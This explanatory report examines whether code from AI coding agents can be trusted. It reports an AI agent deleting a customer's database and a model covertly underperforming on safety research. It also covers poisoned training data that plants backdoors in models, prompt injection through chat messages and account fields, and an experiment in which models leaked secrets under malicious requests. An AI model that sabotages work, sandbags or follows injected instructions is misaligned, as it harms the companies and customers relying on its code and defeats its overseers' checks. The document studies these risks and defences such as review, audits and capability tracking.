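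Thompson could do this because he could change the compiler. He did not need access to the machines that later ran the login program, since their owners would install the program themselves. Thompson disclosed the backdoor publicly himself and concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He credited the idea for the backdoor to an earlier US Air Force study of another operating system.

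Few organisations could follow that advice literally, but the lecture led to practical defences. In the 2000s, the computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a way to test a compiler by building it with a second, independent compiler and comparing the results. Other developers have worked on reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program. If the official program differs from the one outsiders built, they know something other than the source code affected it. Build provenance, by contrast, depends on the build service recording its work accurately.

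The 2003 attempt on Linux relied on much less access. Linux is the kernel, or core, of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Its developers kept the official source code in a system called BitKeeper, whose maker, BitMover, also maintained a public copy for people who used an older tool. In November 2003, an intruder broke into the server that held the copy and added two lines to one file. The lines looked like a harmless check, but they would have let an ordinary user take complete control of any machine running that code.

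Because the intruder couldn't alter the official code, a routine comparison exposed the change. A file in the copy no longer matched the original, and there was no record of anyone approving the new lines. Larry McVoy, the head of BitMover, reported this on the developers' mailing list, where others soon recognised what the lines would do. BitMover repaired the copy, and the change never reached the official kernel.

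In 2005 the Linux developers moved to Git, which their leader, Linus Torvalds, wrote after the project lost its free use of BitKeeper. Git makes tampering like the 2003 attack much harder to hide, though the attack wasn't the reason for the move. It identifies each version by a digest of its contents and history, so an altered copy no longer has the identifier that other developers expect.

Git offers no such protection when the attacker is a trusted member of the project. Most versions of Linux include XZ Utils, a set of free programs for compressing data. For years, Lasse Collin maintained it largely alone and unpaid. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful work. Other accounts, possibly part of the same scheme, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to share control. By 2023, Jia Tan could approve changes and publish official releases.

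Two releases of XZ in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor. It affected the program that handles remote logins on some Linux systems, and would have let anyone with a particular key run commands on those machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed during unrelated testing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and using too much processing power. He traced the delay to XZ and published a warning on 29 March, about five weeks after the first release.

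By then, the backdoor had reached mainly test and development versions of Linux, not the stable versions most companies use. Distributors withdrew the affected releases, and Collin removed the malicious material and published a clean version in May. In April, two foundations that support open-source software warned other projects to be suspicious of unfamiliar contributors who push to become maintainers. The foundations had seen similar approaches elsewhere.

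Part of the XZ backdoor was in the packaged releases but not in the public repository, so people who read only the repository would have missed that part. This strengthened the argument for building programs directly from the code that people review. But a signed record of the build wouldn't have shown that Jia Tan was untrustworthy, because the account was authorized to publish.

The first warning of the Linux and XZ attacks didn't come from someone reading the code. In the Linux attack, a check designed to notice differences between files found a mismatch. The XZ attack was noticed because one unusually curious engineer looked into a half-second delay in logging in.

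### AI models as authors

A coding agent's position is more like Jia Tan's than the Linux intruder's, because the company has given it the right to propose changes. It usually has less power than Jia Tan eventually did. Copilot, for example, can't approve or merge its own work. But companies may relax their checks as an agent builds a good record.

Thompson's problem applies to the model itself. People can read the source code an agent writes, so its work is easier to examine than a compiler's output. They can't read the model in the same way, because it consists of billions of numbers, and no known method can establish from them what code the model would write in every situation. They also can't compare each of the model's answers with an official version, as the Linux developers could with a suspicious file.

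Jha and colleagues review experiments in which researchers corrupted a model's training data so that it suggested insecure code under certain conditions. They write that no method that works at scale can remove a suspected backdoor of this kind without making the model worse at programming in general. An outsider can also plant misleading examples in documentation that an agent consults. Jha and colleagues note that the resulting flaw usually resembles an ordinary defect, so an investigator who finds it may never learn that it was deliberate. Because many companies use the same few models, a single corrupted model could affect many projects at once.

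A model might also insert harmful code without any outside attacker, because of aims it acquired in training. The main public evidence on this comes from the companies that build the models. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, concludes that the risk is very low but not negligible. It bases this on the company's experience with earlier models, on what the company's training rewards, and on tests before release, which found some misaligned behaviour in particular contexts but no coherent dangerous goals. The report also argues that the model couldn't have undermined those tests, partly because it wasn't reliable enough at complex tasks.

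METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments. It also said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

That record is reasonable evidence against sabotage with quick and obvious effects, but weaker evidence against hidden code. The XZ backdoor went unnoticed for about five weeks after its first release even though XZ was open source and widely used, and far fewer people look at a company's private billing system.

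Anthropic and METR were also rating the risk of catastrophic outcomes, which are much more severe than the harms an ordinary company worries about. In April, Cursor deleted PocketOS's database while running the same model, Opus 4.6. The deletion was serious for PocketOS, but it wouldn't count against a rating of this kind. Neither organisation estimated how often the model might accidentally or deliberately write a harmful line into a customer's code.

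Anthropic has since become less confident, rating the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" in its assessment of a later model, Claude Fable 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The new rating doesn't mean that anyone had found Fable 5.1 sabotaging code. But an assessment can become outdated within months, while code that an earlier model wrote may stay in a billing system for years.

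OpenAI's evidence is also mixed. The company reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions across its alignment evaluations. But in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), it also reported that Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so.

A company that uses these models can't determine for itself what they aim to do. Researchers in AI control therefore study how to get useful work, including code, from a model while assuming that it may be untrustworthy. They want the safeguards to hold even if the developer has misjudged the model.

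## How much code review catches

Reviewers can judge code without knowing whether a person, a careless model or a hostile one wrote it. But review protects a company only if reviewers notice the harmful lines, and in experiments they miss many of them.

### What a reviewer sees

The reviewer of the late-fee change sees a diff, which shows the lines Copilot added and removed. The reviewer also sees Copilot's description of the change and the results of the automated tests, some of which Copilot may have written. From these, the reviewer can work out that the fee is £15 and applies only to overdue invoices.

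Whether the change is safe also depends on other facts that aren't in the diff. The diff may show that the new code writes to a log, but not who can read the log. It shows the name of a database field, but not that staff have typed some customers' bank details into it. A new library may appear as one line with a name and a version number, although it contains thousands of lines of code. The packaged library may also differ from its public source code, as it did in the XZ attack.

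Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 people who review code. Asked in an open question what made security hard to check, 44 respondents mentioned a lack of knowledge or training and eight mentioned outside libraries. Others wrote that some flaws appear only when the program runs, or can be found only by knowing how code interacts across the whole application.

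Few reviewers seem to look for security flaws unless something reminds them to. When Braz and Bacchelli asked developers what they focused on during review, nine of the 182 respondents mentioned security. After security came up in the questionnaire, 111 said they always considered it. Some server developers assumed that user interface developers would handle security, and vice versa. Only 21 respondents said that security experts reviewed their changes.

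### Asking for a security review

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a reminder helps. The researchers recruited 150 people online, most of them professional developers, to review 160 lines of Java code that registered users for a web service. They had planted two well-known vulnerabilities in the code. When a database request failed, the program wrote the whole request to a log, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can defeat.

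The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group received no security instructions. The other three were told that the researchers were interested in security issues, and two of these also had to work through a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, some irrelevant to the code, and the other had seven that all applied to it.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the weak algorithm |
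|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with the general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with the tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |
| All participants | 150 | 55 (37%) | 80 (53%) |

The overall rates of 37% and 53% include both people who were asked to look for security issues and people who weren't, so they don't describe either kind of review. An ordinary review is closer to the first row, where 32 of 33 people missed the logged password. That flaw is much like the line in the billing example that copies customers' addresses into a log.

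In a study by Braz and colleagues, one sentence of instruction tripled the share of reviewers who found at least one vulnerability, from 24% (8 of 33) to 72% (84 of 117). They report that the instructions made reviewers eight times more likely to find one, but this figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change in probability when the event is common. The odds were 8 to 25 without instructions and 84 to 33 with them, a roughly eightfold difference.

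The checklists added no statistically significant benefit, even when every question applied to the code, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest one. Participants' comments suggest why any benefit was small. Several who overlooked the weak algorithm didn't know it was weak, and a question about algorithms doesn't supply that knowledge. A few people read the checklist only after finishing the review, or ignored it.

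The task was easier than ordinary review in some ways, because both flaws were visible in a short change and reviewers could understand the code without knowing a larger system. But the participants had never seen the code before and risked nothing by missing a flaw, which made it harder in other ways. They were also volunteers, and more than two-thirds of the people who opened the experiment didn't finish it. The exact percentages may not carry over to a company's own reviewers, but the effect of the instruction is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned.

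### Flaws that don't look like flaws

An earlier experiment distinguished people who hadn't looked for a flaw from people who couldn't recognise one. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The version given to 80 of them inserted a user's text directly into a database command, a mistake textbooks use as a standard example. The version given to the other 66 accepted a number without checking that it was within limits, so an employee could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative number.

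In the first review, 66 people found the flaw in their version. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 20 found it, and 60 never did.

| Flaw | Reviewers | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text inserted into a database command | 80 | 52 | 13 | 15 |
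| Number accepted without limits | 66 | 14 | 7 | 45 |

Both flaws came from a failure to check a user's input, and similar checks would have fixed them. At first, 65% of reviewers found the flaw that looked like a familiar attack, but only 21% found the one that looked like ordinary arithmetic. Two-thirds still hadn't found the arithmetic flaw after learning that the code had a flaw to find.

Few real reviewers get such a warning, so the second round is a generous estimate of what closer attention can achieve. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose an obscure flaw, but an agent may also write such a flaw by accident, especially by breaking a rule known only within the company, such as who may receive a discount.

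### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a company's developers and agents write 20 serious flaws a year, an invented figure. If one reviewer finds 53% of them, about nine reach the main code. If a second reviewer finds 53% of those nine, about four remain. The result depends heavily on the detection rate:

| Share each reviewer finds | Left after one reviewer | Left after two independent reviewers |
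|---|---|---|
| 53% (weak algorithm, all participants) | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| 37% (logged password, all participants) | 12.6 | 7.9 |
| 21% (weak algorithm, no instructions) | 15.8 | 12.5 |
| 3% (logged password, no instructions) | 19.4 | 18.8 |

The last column assumes that the reviewers are independent, meaning that a flaw the first one missed is no harder for the second to find. That is rarely true, even if the two never speak, because some flaws are harder for everyone to find. Suppose ten of the 20 flaws are as recognisable as the database mistake in the 2021 experiment and ten are as obscure as the unchecked number. A reviewer finds 43% of them on average, so two reviewers would together miss 6.5 if they were independent. They would actually miss 1.2 of the recognisable flaws and 6.2 of the obscure ones, 7.4 in total. More reviewers of the same kind would mostly find flaws that the first was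 likely to find anyway.

Two reviewers from the same team tend to share training, habits and mistaken beliefs about the system. They also read the same description of the change, which tells them what it is supposed to do and so where to look. The second may read less carefully after seeing that the first has approved the change. A security specialist would probably catch more of what the first reviewer missed than a teammate would, but Braz and Bacchelli's survey suggests that few changes get a specialist's review.

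### More code, fewer comments per line

These experiments gave people a short code change and as much time as they wanted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI-written code is overwhelming human review. It cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

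The laboratories' review records are private, so Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. They took the merged changes that a person other than the author had reviewed, and counted how many comments people attached to particular lines per thousand lines changed.

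In early 2024, reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 1.44 (36% of the earlier level) for changes with traces of AI use, such as a coding tool's signature, and to 1.82 (46%) for other changes.

The share of changes that somebody reviewed was much more stable. It stayed near 80% for changes without traces of AI and was 71% in June 2026 for changes with them. This gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more regular contributors. However, the share fell for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and only 20% in June 2026, though the June figure was 44% in projects that had been active throughout.

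According to the paper's monthly totals, the average reviewed change in early 2024 had about 370 lines and 1.4 comments. In June 2026, changes without traces of AI averaged about 600 lines and those with them about 770, and both kinds received about 1.1 comments. Comments per change therefore fell by roughly a quarter, and the rest of the decline in comments per line came from larger changes. The line counts include generated files and copied libraries, which reviewers may reasonably skip.

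A comment is also an imperfect sign of attention. A reviewer who reads a change carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves no comment, and better code needs fewer comments. Automated tools may now catch small mistakes before a person looks. The signatures also miss a lot of AI use, so the group without traces certainly contains AI-written code, which may be why its rate fell too. Bodkin and colleagues say the decline only suggests reduced attention. Public projects may also differ from the laboratories' private work.

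The growth in the amount of code is harder to explain away. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code per quarter than in early 2024. Unless total review time also nearly tripled, reviewers spend less time on each line. Review time probably matters for security, because in the 2022 experiment people who spent longer reviewing were more likely to find the logged password, and people with longer interruptions were less likely to.

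Reviewers take more care with agents' security-related pull requests. Siddiq and colleagues found that projects took longer to review these than agents' other pull requests, and merged a smaller share. But rejection depended more on how complex and wordy a pull request was than on whether it explicitly dealt with security. Short, simple changes may therefore get past reviewers more easily, whatever the code does.

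### A million lines in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an engineer merging more code than anyone could have read in the time available. Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. In May 2026, eleven days after starting, Sumner merged a change that added just over a million lines. To read them all in that time, someone would have had to read more than one line a second, day and night.

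Sumner relied on other checks. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and at least two others reviewed the code each copy wrote. The reviewers saw the diff but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. They caught, for example, a mistake that would have made the program release the same memory twice. Sumner checked that the discrepancies they caught were real, and also read a lot of the code next to the original.

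The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million comparisons between what the program does and what it should do. The tests were written in a different language from either version, so they could run unchanged on both. Sumner merged the translation after it passed the suite on every supported type of machine, with no tests skipped or deleted.

Users and developers have since found 19 faults that the translation introduced, and Bun's team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked a result also did necessary work. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program, but Rust omits the equivalent line from the version that users receive. The feature therefore worked in developers' tests and failed after release, although a reviewer comparing the two lines would have seen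 a faithful translation.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model. The 19 faults are only those that someone has noticed. The program had already passed a million comparisons, but 11 rounds of AI security review after the merge found more flaws, which the team fixed. The team also ran parts of the program on automatically generated inputs about 100 billion times, which led to around 15 more proposed fixes.

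In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely says that a rewrite like Bun's needs an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. A translation also has the advantage that the old program shows what the new one should do. The billing company has no earlier version of its late fee to compare with Copilot's, so someone must decide the correct behaviour before any test can check it.

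### How many bugs AI reviewers find

AI reviewers don't get tired, and a company can run one on every change. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how many real bugs AI reviewers find. The study used 1,000 past changes from 98 public projects, and each change contained a bug that people had later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and people discovered the other half afterwards. Each AI reviewer received the project as it stood at the time and wrote a ranked list of problems, without being told that there was a bug.

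The best one, running Claude Opus 5, identified the bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost about $3, so most companies could afford one for every change.

Two other benchmarks from 2026 produced much lower figures. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that AI reviewers raised only about 40% of the issues that human reviewers raised in real projects. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 changes to public Python projects and found that the best caught about a third of the known defects. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, caught 8.1%, even though 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by how sensible its comments looked would have badly overestimated how many defects it caught.

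Pereira and colleagues' results differ from Yang and colleagues' partly because of the models they tested. Pereira and colleagues published in November but tested GPT-5.2 and smaller models, not the latest ones. The defects they used were also harder to find, because all of them had escaped the original human review. Both teams tested GPT-5-mini, which found about a third of the bugs of this kind in each study. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of them in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, so the higher figure seems the better guide to current models.

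Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught but only 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, the people and the model caught 82.1% of the bugs. If their misses had been unrelated, the figure would have been 86%, so the model comes fairly close to being an independent second reviewer. It did better than people on severe bugs, while people were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain.

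This combined figure depends on the assumption that people review just as well when they can see an AI's comments. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which such comments redirected expert developers' attention. The experts found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. Combining human and AI review might work better if people finished their own review before reading the AI's.

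The billing company should expect worse results than these, because its code is private. On 800 changes from two large private repositories, the AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the public projects, and the rest required knowledge of the wider system or a test run. The reviewers also did worse on large changes, which are becoming more common. They could search the whole project, unlike a person who looks only at the diff, but they seldom ran the code (Opus 5 did so in about 10% of its steps). Misleading descriptions and comments can also lead an AI reviewer to the wrong conclusion.

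All three benchmarks used mistakes that people had eventually noticed, and most weren't security flaws. None measured how often an AI reviewer finds code that its author tried to hide. If the reviewer is another copy of the model that wrote the code, it may share that model's blind spots, and possibly its aims. Using a model from another company would reduce that risk, though models trained on similar material may still miss similar things.

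Pereira and colleagues conclude from a detection rate of one-third that AI reviewers should assist people rather than decide alone what a project merges. Newer models have roughly doubled that rate on comparable bugs, but the advice still seems sound for code that will handle secrets or private data, since even the best reviewer missed more than a quarter of the bugs under fairly good conditions.

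### Testing whether people understand the code

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which directly check whether anyone understands the code an organisation depends on. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, study it, and then question the people responsible for it. Those people may use AI to find and display the code but not to analyse it or answer for them. For each important aspect of the design and the code, at least one of them must be able to explain how it works and why they built it that way. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody can do that fully.

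A failed audit would stop the release of anything that depends on the work until the team had fixed what the audit found. After repeated failures, the unit could lose its right to release software at all. The proposal applies to the companies that build the most advanced AI models, where a flaw in research code could pass into a new model and be expensive to remove.

The paper gives an invented example in which a team has built a system that tests versions of a model and promotes the best one. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, the code passes its tests, and someone has reviewed every change. An auditor asks what happens when a test run stops early, and the team's leader answers that the system excludes it. A colleague opens the code and finds that the system fills in the missing scores with typical values, so an unfinished run could win, and nobody in the room knows whether one ever has.

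Auditors can't examine everything, so they would sample. If a share *f* of the work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if 5% would. Sampling can show that a team has generally lost track of its code, but it is unlikely to find a single harmful line.

Nobody has tried the method at an AI laboratory. Bodkin and colleagues recommend a pilot and acknowledge that the grading rules are immature. Staff would get little notice of the meeting because they might otherwise cram for it. Auditors who depend on the laboratory for income or access might hesitate to fail it. The audits also require scarce experts, so a billing company would need a simpler check. Each month, its manager could pick a recent change and ask the developer who approved it to explain what it does with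 customers' data.

Developers can also understand a program and still miss a problem in it. One might explain the late-fee calculation perfectly but overlook the line that writes addresses to a log. An audit would help more after addresses have been logged, because if somebody understands the code, the company can quickly work out which addresses the log contains and how to stop it from collecting more.

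### Replacing reading with tests

The opposing view is that people no longer need to read most code if the automated checks are good enough. Anthropic seems to be moving this way. Bodkin and colleagues report that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes a process there in which AI reviews the code and people step in only for exceptions.

The measurements partly support this view. In the 2021 experiment, 79% of reviewers overlooked a missing check for negative numbers, which a test that enters a negative number would catch every time. Tests also rerun after each change, whereas a reviewer reads a line once. When people can state exactly what a program should do, as with Bun, tests give better evidence than reading the code.

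But a test covers only what somebody thought to check. The late-fee tests might cover every amount on every invoice but not the log. If Copilot wrote both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding could produce both a wrong fee and a test that passes when the fee is wrong. Hidden behaviour that depends on a particular date or customer would pass any suite that didn't include that case. Bodkin and colleagues add that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate by itself, and that the automated checks are also software that someone has to understand.

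Reviewers can find behaviour that nobody thought to test, but the experiments suggest that they often miss it, especially when they are hurried or looking for something else. The company's limited review time is therefore best spent on the few files where a small edit has large effects. In the billing system, these include the workflow files, the definition of the database view and the list of outside libraries. They are short and change rarely, and the company can ask reviewers specifically for a security review, the one measure that clearly helped in the 2022 experiment.

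## Restricting what a program can do, whoever wrote it

A reviewer can keep customers' addresses out of a log only by noticing the line of code that puts them there. A company can also make such a line fail even if nobody notices it. To do this, it treats every author of code as untrusted, whether that is a careless model, a hostile model or a tired employee. A compiler, which checks a program before it runs, or a runtime, the software a program runs on, then enforces the same fixed limits on all of their code.

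Operating systems and databases already enforce some limits of this kind. The view of monthly totals, for example, keeps bank details away from any billing code the agent writes. But these limits mostly control which data a program can open, and have little effect on what it does with the data. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may read a private file and may also contact its model over the internet. A sandbox that permits both actions can't stop the agent from putting the file's contents in its next message to the model. To prevent that, a system has to track the data or restrict the code that handles it.

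### Capabilities, labels and noninterference

A programming language is capability-safe if its programs can use resources only through capabilities, which they can't forge. A capability, as Hardy proposed it, combines a reference to a resource with the right to access it. In most languages, any line of a program can open a file by name. In a capability-safe language, the line needs a file object that another part of the program has passed to it, so the objects a function receives determine what it can affect.

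Odersky and colleagues add two requirements. Capabilities must control every effect that matters for safety, apart from those the runtime can contain. The language must also be able to express that a particular function is pure, meaning that it uses no capabilities. A pure function can calculate and return a result, but it can't write to a file, send a message or change anything outside itself.

Information-flow control tracks data by giving each piece a label. Anything a program computes from several pieces gets a combined label, and the system checks this label against the destination before releasing the result. Most versions for programming languages build on a model by Dorothy Denning, according to *Verifying Type Soundness for Nontransitive Information Flow Security* (2026). In Denning's model, the labels form a lattice, which means that an order (written ⊑) determines where data may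 flow and that any two labels can be combined (written ⊔).

One kind of label lists the people who may read the data, as Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, explain. Suppose the company and Ms Smith may read Smith's billing record, while the company and Mr Jones may read Jones's. Only people on both lists may read something computed from both records:

{company, Smith} ⊔ {company, Jones} = {company}

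If a bug puts Jones's address on Smith's invoice, the invoice's label no longer includes Smith, and the system will not send it to her. A second kind of label records whether data came from a trusted source, and any untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted.

Noninterference is the strict property that such systems aim for. Let *p* be a program's public input, *s* its secret input, and O(*p*, *s*) everything that a particular observer sees when the program runs. The program has noninterference for that observer if

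O(*p*, *s*₁) = O(*p*, *s*₂) for all *p*, *s*₁ and *s*₂

Replacing every secret with a different one would not change what the observer sees, so the observer can't learn anything about the secrets from the run. Two test runs with different secrets can expose a violation of this property, but they can't prove that it holds, because it covers every possible input.

For the billing job, the observer might be the coding agent, which can read the job's log. The formula holds if the log only ever contains the word "finished", but not if it gives the number of overdue customers, because that number depends on the records. The company may still be happy for the agent to know the number. When the observer is Ms Smith, the formula has to fail, since her invoice must depend on her record. The company therefore needs to decide what each observer may learn, and to limit the results released wherever strict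 noninterference would make the program useless.

Most proofs of noninterference also allow a small leak. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains that almost all such guarantees are "termination-insensitive", meaning they disregard what an observer learns from whether the program finishes. A nightly job can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question per run by either hanging or finishing. At that rate, it would take about 55 years to report which of 20,000 customers were overdue. But the leak is no longer small if another program automatically reruns the job after every failure, because each rerun can reveal another answer.

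### How TACIT handles private data

Odersky and colleagues built TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities in Types) to apply these ideas to code from an AI agent. They trust the compiler, the runtime and a library of approved operations, but not the model, the code it writes or any outside text it reads. They assume the model may be fully cooperating with an attacker.

The agent acts by submitting short programs in Scala 3. Every value in a Scala program has a type, such as text or whole number, and the compiler rejects code that uses a value in a way its type doesn't allow. An experimental feature called capture checking also records in each type which capabilities the value can use. A function that writes to a log therefore has a different type from one that only calculates.

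When a program reads a file from a directory that the user has marked as classified, the library returns the text in a wrapper called `Classified`. The program can store the wrapper and pass it around, but only code with a special permission can open it, and the agent's code doesn't have that permission.

To process the text, the program passes a function to an operation called `map`, which applies it to the wrapper's contents and puts the result in a new wrapper. `map` accepts only pure functions. If the agent supplies a function that also writes to a file or contacts a website, the types don't match and the compiler rejects the whole program before any of it runs.

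TACIT compiles the agent's code in a safe mode, which forbids language features that could hide a capability from the compiler. Error messages must be handled separately, because any calculation can fail and the message may contain private data. When the program runs, TACIT turns these failures into ordinary values, which the library can also wrap.

If the program prints a wrapped value, the agent sees only `Classified(****)`, while the real contents appear on the user's terminal. The agent's program can also send wrapped text to a second model that the user trusts, perhaps one running on the user's computer. That model could summarise a contract, for example, and its summary comes back wrapped.

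### The billing job with wrapped records

The billing job could work the same way. This sketch simplifies TACIT's library and reads the customer records from a file:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/billing") {
  val records  = readClassified("customers.csv")
  val invoices = records.map(makeInvoices)
  writeClassified("invoices.csv", invoices)
  println(invoices)   // the agent sees Classified(****)
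}
```

The coding agent writes `makeInvoices`, which calculates the charges and adds the late fee. A mailing program that the agent can't edit sends the invoices, and it has permission to open the wrapper. If the records were in a database, the company's library would hold the password and return the records already wrapped.

Now suppose the agent leaves in a line from debugging:

```scala
val invoices = records.map { text =>
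  log.append(text)
  makeInvoices(text)
}
```

The function now uses the capability `log`, so `map` won't accept it and the program doesn't compile. Moving the line outside `map` wouldn't leak anything either, because the program has only the wrapper there and would log `Classified(****)`.

One wrapper around the whole file doesn't keep each customer's data separate. `makeInvoices` could put Jones's bank details on Smith's invoice without any side effect, so the compiler would accept it. The company could instead wrap each record separately and run the function on one customer at a time. It would also have to remove the library's operations for combining wrapped values.

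These rules hold only if the agent can't change them. Odersky and colleagues designed TACIT to check the programs an agent uses to act, and their server compiles each one in safe mode. The billing job, however, runs later, so the company's pipeline would have to compile it in safe mode and take the library from a repository the agent can't edit. Library code can also be marked exempt from the safe-mode rules, on the understanding that a programmer has verified it some other way, so the company would need to control who may add that mark.

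### What the TACIT tests measured

Odersky and colleagues tested two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, on a sample project with a directory of secrets. Each model did 12 ordinary tasks, such as summarising a classified incident report, once with each of 10 different prompt injections. It also received 11 requests that were themselves malicious. Five asked for secrets directly, and six used a false pretext, such as an administrator dealing with an emergency. Each model went through these 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once without.

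| Model | Trials with no leak, wrapped | Trials with no leak, unwrapped | Ordinary tasks completed, wrapped | Ordinary tasks completed, unwrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 (100%) | 129 (98.5%) | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 131 (100%) | 120 (91.6%) | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Most of the leaks came from malicious requests. Without the wrapper, MiniMax leaked secrets in 8 of the 11 malicious trials but in only 3 of the 120 with injections. Sonnet resisted every injection and leaked secrets in two malicious trials. The wrapper therefore made much more difference for MiniMax, which has weaker safety training. For Sonnet, the difference of two trials could easily be chance.

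No leaks occurred in 262 wrapped trials, but a true leak rate of about 1% could produce the same result. The stronger reason to trust the wrapper is the argument that no program the compiler accepts can open it, though that argument is incomplete. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the basic type system, but Odersky and colleagues say that a further proof is needed to show that safe mode provides all the guarantees it is meant to.

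The wrapper didn't reduce the number of tasks the models completed. Sonnet scored much lower without the wrapper, but this may be an artefact, because Sonnet often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

Writing Scala instead of calling tools in the usual way made little difference to scores on two standard benchmarks. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% without. The five-problem difference may be due to chance, although Odersky and colleagues suggest that general programming relies on shell commands that are awkward to express through their library.

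The SWE-bench result is weak evidence of how hard it would be to write a billing job this way. The agent used Scala to read files and run commands, but TACIT didn't check the code that the agent wrote into the project. To get the compiler's guarantee for the job itself, a company would have to write the job in Scala's safe mode, and nobody has measured how well agents write large programs in that mode.

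Odersky and colleagues list three things that TACIT doesn't prevent. The agent's program may still produce wrong results. For example, a program that issues a £400 invoice instead of a £40 one would compile. A pure function can also take longer for some secrets than for others, which leaks information through timing, one of Lampson's covert channels. Finally, any external command the agent is allowed to start runs outside the Scala compiler's control. TACIT can restrict which commands the agent starts but not what each one does, so its designers recommend adding a sandbox.

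### CaMeL and the opposite problem

A team at Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python, but never reads the data the program will handle. A quarantined model reads the data and extracts values from it, but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.

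Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a colleague's email address in a group chat and email that person about a meeting at 3pm. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the chat, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the message. Someone in the chat may have posted hidden instructions to forward the user's files. The quarantined model might follow them, but it can only return a value that the program treats as an address, so it can't add steps to the program.

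It can still return the wrong address, so the interpreter checks the address against a policy before the program sends the message. The policy might block any recipient that came from an untrusted source.

CaMeL keeps the data away from the privileged model, which writes the program, because hostile text in the data could change what the model writes. It assumes the model itself can be trusted. The billing company has the opposite problem, because its data is mostly harmless but the author of its code may be careless or hostile. A hostile author who has never seen a customer record could still write a program that emails all of them to a stranger. Only the interpreter's checks could stop that program, and only if a policy limited who may receive the records.

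The company might face both problems at once. A customer could type instructions for AI models into the name field of an account, and a coding agent that opened the record while debugging might follow them. Withholding the records protects the agent from those instructions, but the agent's code could still misuse the records.

CaMeL's pattern also can't help when the untrusted data determines which actions are necessary, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out. Coding agents often face this when they work from a bug report, because they have to read the report before they know what to do.

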